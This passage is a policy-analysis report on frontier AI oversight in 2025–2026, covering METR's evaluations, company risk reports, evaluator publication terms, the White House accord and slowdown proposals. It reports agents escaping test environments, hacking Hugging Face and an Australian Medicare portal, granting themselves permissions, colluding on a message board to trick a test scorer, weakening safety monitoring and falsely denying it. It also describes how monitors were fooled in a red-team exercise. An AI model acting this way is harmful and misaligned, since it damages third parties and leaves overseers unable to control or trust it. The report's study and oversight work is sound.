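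OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described stricter requirements from research through release, including closed test environments and close monitoring of models that its own staff use. OpenAI's pauses weaken the claim that no company would slow down alone, but they were short and partial, and they provide little evidence about whether it would accept a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it.

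OpenAI can change the new rules as easily as the old ones. Like Anthropic, it covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so it could weaken the Preparedness Framework without changing what it wrote for regulators.

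## What company reporting and outside evaluators revealed, 2025–2026

A company can rewrite its safety policy at any time, so outsiders need a way to find out what its models actually do. The broadest attempt so far is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which the non-profit evaluator METR published in May 2026.

### One report on four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable model it was then using internally, including the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. Each also supplied confidential information about how its staff used AI, how it monitored that AI and how quickly its models were improving. Separately, Anthropic let a METR researcher spend three weeks trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents.

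METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if the results were easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions.

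Much of the evidence on motive came from 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, agents had escaped from test environments, given themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. The incidents came from companies' public documents, private reports to METR and METR's own tests. The total is a poor guide to how common such behaviour is, because nobody counted the tasks that went well, and a company that monitors its agents carefully will find more cases. But METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

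A model's opportunity to misbehave depended on how well it was monitored. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. An Anthropic researcher acting as a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning in a similar way to solve hard problems. METR therefore thought that a current model would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

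METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to become substantially less certain within months.

The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR had done its first work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. It later asked people not to call that work an audit. For the 2026 report, each company decided which of its confidential information METR could include, and could ask METR to leave the company's name off a piece of evidence. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response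 to their comments.

A company could also have dropped out before approving its information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It challenged only the more important redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These pressures work in the companies' favour, so METR's worrying findings deserve more confidence than its reassuring ones.

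### The break-in at Hugging Face

Seven weeks after METR published the report, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment it believed was sealed. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. METR had evaluated one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to Sol. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI had not released, and METR had said that a test just before release would miss this kind of danger.

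OpenAI was slow to realise that its own models were responsible. By the time it did, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI and, according to The Decoder, at least a week had passed since the agents first misbehaved. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly later in July, then added that the agents had also compromised login details on four other platforms. In August, it said at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems had continued after 13 July.

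METR concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. The attack does not strictly contradict that conclusion, but OpenAI did not know for at least a week that it had anything to investigate.

OpenAI promised to let METR assess the agents' behaviour. On 28 July, METR said that to investigate such an incident thoroughly, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of the data to find out what caused the problem. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

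OpenAI and the investigators planned a two-day investigation. Reuters reported that it grew to six days over three visits after the researchers found gaps in the data, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The investigators, who took no payment, were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and arranged conversations with staff.

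The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used a message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In their reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. They worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, but rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

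The agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. As Greenblatt explains, the team was not to assess:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach extended
- the earlier incidents in training, or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems
- whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

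The team also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had little time to read the transcripts. Even if all three investigators had worked on all six days, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, with less than seven minutes for each. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the team's warning that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

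OpenAI redacted confidential information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The two groups said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting. The report describes in detail what the agents did during one week. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own report to learn why the company failed to notice, and the investigators did not see that report before publication or check it.

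### Cases the companies disclosed themselves

By 16 October, OpenAI had described 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. On 20 October, ABC News reported, it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among these admissions. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, the magazine Information Age reported. Until then, it had no reason to look for other damage or warn anyone whose data might be at risk. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident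 "completely unacceptable". California's SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, because the law requires companies to report incidents to a state office, not to the victim.

The published cases were also only a selection, since OpenAI told California's attorney general about more than 80 losses of control during testing. A company that chooses which cases to publish can leave out the most embarrassing ones, and readers cannot tell whether it did.

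Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused some internal testing and made its test environments more secure. It later let outside testing resume under stricter rules. By early October, METR was also investigating the incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

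### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". Later that month, both companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that called for independent evaluation but contained no details of how it should work.

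The companies were less generous in private, according to Reuters. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas included having employees watch evaluators work and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that allowed an evaluator to publish confidential information only with the company's consent.

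Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while new ones would need its approval at first. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, but that it removed confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

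Between 21 July and 11 August, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found several flaws, which OpenAI said it had since fixed in the safeguards it was using. The researchers had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but could publish only a broad summary and had no independent right to reveal what OpenAI had redacted. They expected future evaluations to be more open.

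More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued, as Tom's Guide noted, that evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. On 14 October METR published its own conditions, which included private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

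### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) appeared the next day. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Reuters reported that six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

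Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question a redaction publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms meet much of what METR had asked for. Evaluators in the second of Anthropic's three tiers have similar publication rights but less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

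OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it, with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are research organisations that study how AI models behave and what happens inside them. The table compares the arrangements at the two companies.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrow question, in this case the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
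| Anthropic, second tier | A wider range of information | Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices, with access close to an employee's | Similar publication rules to the second tier |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | A team of six for four months, with OpenAI choosing which staff they can talk to |
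| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first, with a separate review of monitoring still under negotiation |
| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models that only OpenAI staff use |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

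OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-like access on 12 September. In a thezvi post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangements fell well short of that pledge. The projects are short, and the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and they would have no mandate to settle another dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

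Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the testimony most likely to embarrass it.

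Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, apparently for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. All three criticised the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have an obvious grievance, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, said that while he worked there he saw evaluators bargain for small improvements in access.

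OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, with longer projects to follow, and said that each evaluator gets the access its own assessment needs. Matching access to the assessment is reasonable for a narrow technical study, but it does not answer the objection in Mother Jones that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators look at. A company can keep an evaluator away from a problem by agreeing only to a study of something else.

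### Too few people, chosen by the company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that employee-like access brings as many documents as an employee receives, and that a small team will spend most of its time keeping up. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell still thought the arrangement was better than nothing. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was much more positive and called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

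METR cannot easily send more people. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Money is less of a problem, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Frontier companies compete for many of the same people, so there may be no quick way to staff several embedded teams at once.

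A second worry is that the company chooses its evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know something is expected in return for their privileged access, even if nobody tells them so. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for that work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An evaluator with those ties could lose a lot of business over a damning report, and the arrangement seems to be just what the open letter warned against.

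Anthropic concedes that standards for funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. METR already refuses payment for its independent assessments. This removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs access, and that need influenced its reports even when it was not paid. Letting a regulator or an independent body assign evaluators would address the problem more directly. This would work even with only three or four evaluators, because a company could no longer reject the one it feared.

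The companies have better grounds for worrying about trade secrets. METR disclosed in August that it had had two notable security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and others later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but an organisation that holds secrets from several frontier companies is an attractive target. Companies can reasonably require supervised computers and limits on working for rivals without controlling the evaluators' conclusions.

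Deciding what to redact is harder because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the clearest example.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published the first of these reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in October 2025. Anthropic's pilot report had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared drafts with METR both with and without redactions, and did so again for METR's March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

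METR was more critical in May. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it.

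Anthropic's next risk report, in August, described the situation on 15 July. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could by then order an outside review but had not. Anthropic brought in METR anyway, for two reviews with very different access. For one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Under terms that predated the October announcement, Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither.

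To review the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores and training information, and interviewed the people building the models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic had written that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold at which AI doubles the speed of progress. On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it thought the August report had understated how much AI was accelerating research.

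METR published its evidence the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether it supports the conclusions. The details also call for caution because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

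The new terms worked as intended in one respect, because Anthropic could not suppress a conclusion it might have preferred to keep private. But the review appeared 16 weeks after the date the August report described. A frontier company can train and start using a new model in that time, so readers who wanted to know whether Anthropic's current models were safe learned only about its July models.

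### What the findings changed

By early December 2026, there was no public evidence that an outside evaluator's finding had delayed a model at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI paused training in August because of the Hugging Face attack and its own assessment of Astra, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Anthropic stopped its outside cybersecurity tests after discovering its own incidents. Evaluators may have influenced some of these decisions in private.

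Outside evaluators changed some company practices. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring. Evaluators also got better terms. In 2023 METR could not make its findings public, but by October 2026 it could publish findings about Anthropic without the company having a veto. METR's criticism in May may have helped persuade Anthropic to provide much better evidence about automated research later in the year, though Anthropic also had to keep a promise it made in September.

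The finding about research speed had the most potential to affect development. Shortly before METR published it, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's assessment may have hastened the change, though Anthropic was already moving in that direction.

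Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to the extra security research, record-keeping and testing in its policy, and in some cases to an outside review. But its promises to delay depend on its rivals, so if one is close behind and careless, Anthropic can accept everything METR found and continue training.

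## Calls to slow down and what followed, 2026

Anthropic could accept METR's findings and carry on because no rule required it or its rivals to slow down. During 2026, the heads of several frontier companies began asking for such rules. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some releases and training runs for safety reasons, mostly by weeks. No measurement yet showed that the industry as a whole was advancing more slowly.

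### The first calls, June and July

In June, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build their successors. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the essay ended by calling for a slowdown and raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. A few days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post proposing an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. The same post listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

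The attack on Hugging Face in July increased support for slowing down. More than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). One signatory, OpenAI's Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to strengthen its defences. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' problem in the same terms as the two-company game.

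Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in the same month. Without legal backing, such a body could only ask its members to cooperate, whereas FINRA, the private regulator for stockbrokers, can force a firm out of the business.

### Amodei's three steps

The most influential proposal came on 12 September, in Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next generation. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

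He had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling powerful ones. He now thought that an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
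3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this step lets others check what the company does but doesn't slow it down, and that every step that would slow it down depends on somebody else. The objection is correct, but the first step could make the second easier, because embedded evaluators could quickly detect if a company cheated on a pact.

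The third step is the least developed. Amodei compared a limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought such a limit was at the edge of what was possible. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but to check a limit on how much AI contributes to research, they would need access to a company's internal work. Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

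### Replies from rivals, Trump and China

Altman agreed within days that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were also supportive. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

Altman wrote on 14 September that by pacing he meant progress that would still be rapid but slower than it could have been, not a stop. He said the older safety frameworks had concentrated on finished models and that companies now needed to make development itself safer. The Free Press Journal reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he wanted government help mainly with international coordination and thought companies should first do what they could alone.

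Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the main Chinese reply came from Xi Jinping, who called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. This reaction was predictable, since Amodei's essay also argued for denying China chips. The two governments made some progress on a smaller matter. In a later essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may limit the damage from an accident, but it does not affect how fast either country builds new models.

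### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, whose companies had both signed the White House and Seoul commitments.

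The accord is one page long and has four layers. The middle column of the table follows the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

| Layer | What each company promises | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways | How much danger is too much, and whether the company must then stop |
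| Internal checks | Empower a team to confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can overrule the people who build and sell the models |
| Outside assessment | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls | Who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and how often the checks take place |
| Board oversight | Appoint an independent committee of directors to receive reports from the internal team and outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Whether anyone outside the company ever reads those reports |

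No layer requires a company to publish anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial. Less than a week after the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what their evaluators could publish.

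The accord also lacks the Seoul commitments' promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its own thresholds. A company can follow all four layers and still train its next model as fast as it likes. The accord's addition to the earlier promises is the board's role, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told about a problem.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. The text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

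The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, might be able to enforce the accord. It can sue companies for deceiving customers, and has done so when they broke promises in their own privacy policies. In the accord, the companies say that they are committed to these steps whether or not the law requires them, and that they want to build trust with customers and the public. If a company signed and never appointed a board committee, the FTC would have a fairly simple case that the company had misled people, provided that the promise mattered to customers.

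Most other breaches would be harder to prove. The accord asks for "robust" controls and an "independent" auditor without defining either word, so a company with weak controls could argue that it had complied. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can order the company to change and seek fines if the company breaks the order. A company could also publicly withdraw from the accord and have no further obligations under it. The commission would also have to be willing to bring a case over a document that the president had signed and promoted as voluntary. The FTC could therefore punish a signatory that ignored the accord completely, but the threat of such punishment gives other signatories little reason to do more than the minimum.

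### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, asked Congress for laws. He continued to oppose a full pause, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. His five principles, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out, would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
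- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or outsiders it licenses, would test models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require every frontier company to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it.
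- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency could stop a company from training or deploying a model that had reached a certain level of capability if its safety and security did not match.

The second principle would let a government act on auditors' findings, which neither SB 53 nor the accord does. Covering training and internal use also addresses METR's complaint that tests before release come too late.

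The speed limit is the newest idea. If a new model would let researchers work twice as fast as the old one, a 14-day wait would set them back 7 days, because the work they do with the old model in that time would take only 7 days with the new one. A 90-day wait would set them back 45 days. If the new model made research only 10 percent faster, a 14-day wait would delay them by little more than a day. The limit, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, therefore slows a company more as AI takes over more of its research.

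How long the speed limit would delay progress also depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable. A company could make ten small improvements, each below the threshold, and never have to wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that has called for a pause. Lifland generously assumes that a 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. In the model, the wait delays AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These medians are very uncertain and depend on the group's assumptions about how fast automated research would go.

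### OpenAI's alternative

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far superintelligent AI could exceed human abilities, and to let society raise the limits as safety methods improved. Before a model passed each capability threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

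The two plans differ most on who would enforce them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Amodei wants Congress to give agencies the power to block a model, while OpenAI does not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without enforcement, OpenAI's thresholds would be another set of voluntary commitments.

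OpenAI proposes to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Lower perplexity is better. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that typically gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

A perplexity threshold is harder to argue about than a vague phrase in a safety framework, but it has serious limits. Pachocki has acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could put its computation into reasoning instead, and its model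 would keep getting more capable without passing the threshold. OpenAI also proposes to use other evaluations, but they would help only if they detected these improvements.

### Are the plans self-serving?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf remarked that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic sold the shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion.

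Others accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, did so in 2025. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that established companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, also reports his complaint that Amodei said much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

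A leading company could gain from a speed limit. If Anthropic is three months ahead at the industry's present speed, and everyone then works at half that speed, its rivals will need six months to reach where it is now. But most of the plan would burden Anthropic. It would let an agency stop the company's training runs, and the waiting period would most hurt the companies that rely most on AI for research. The rules would also not apply to start-ups far behind the frontier. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, as thezvi notes approvingly. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. In October, though, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists had to promise changes, including to the part on state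 laws. The company's lobbying will be better evidence of its motives than its chief executive's essays.

### Are they too weak?

Karpf also objects that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November essay partly addresses this by calling for the government to have the power to block models. On thezvi, Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the risk reports and audits would be strong enough, since a company could satisfy the letter of the law with a weak report, as Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 shows.

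Lifland thinks Amodei underestimates how long a slowdown would have to last. If making very powerful AI safe takes many years, the American lead over China is too short for the United States to slow down alone, and an international agreement becomes necessary. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, to show China that its offer of an agreement was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which nobody has measured.

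Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability and safety, while Lifland prefers a cap on the computation that companies use for AI research. A regulator can measure computation more easily than danger, and Anthropic has complained that tests of dangerous capabilities give ambiguous results. But a cap would slow research that posed no danger, unless it exempted safety work. An exemption would give companies a reason to label other projects as safety work.

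### Does antitrust law forbid a joint slowdown?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that shared methods of testing for dangerous behaviour would probably have a good defence under this rule. A pact not to train larger models would be riskier, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output.

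Felstead concludes in an article for Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Even a pause intended to improve safety may be illegal. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Felstead had warned in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that the mere risk of an investigation could discourage cooperation that benefits the public.

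According to Lawfare, the Justice Department and the FTC could reduce that risk without a new law by issuing guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would do more for companies that wanted to share tests than for those that wanted to agree on a pause. Amodei thought such an agreement might need an antitrust waiver.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step, but it does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, and it would not stop Congress from limiting how fast all companies move. It is therefore a poor excuse for a company that has not delayed its own model. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a law to start giving the public more assurance.

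### Public releases

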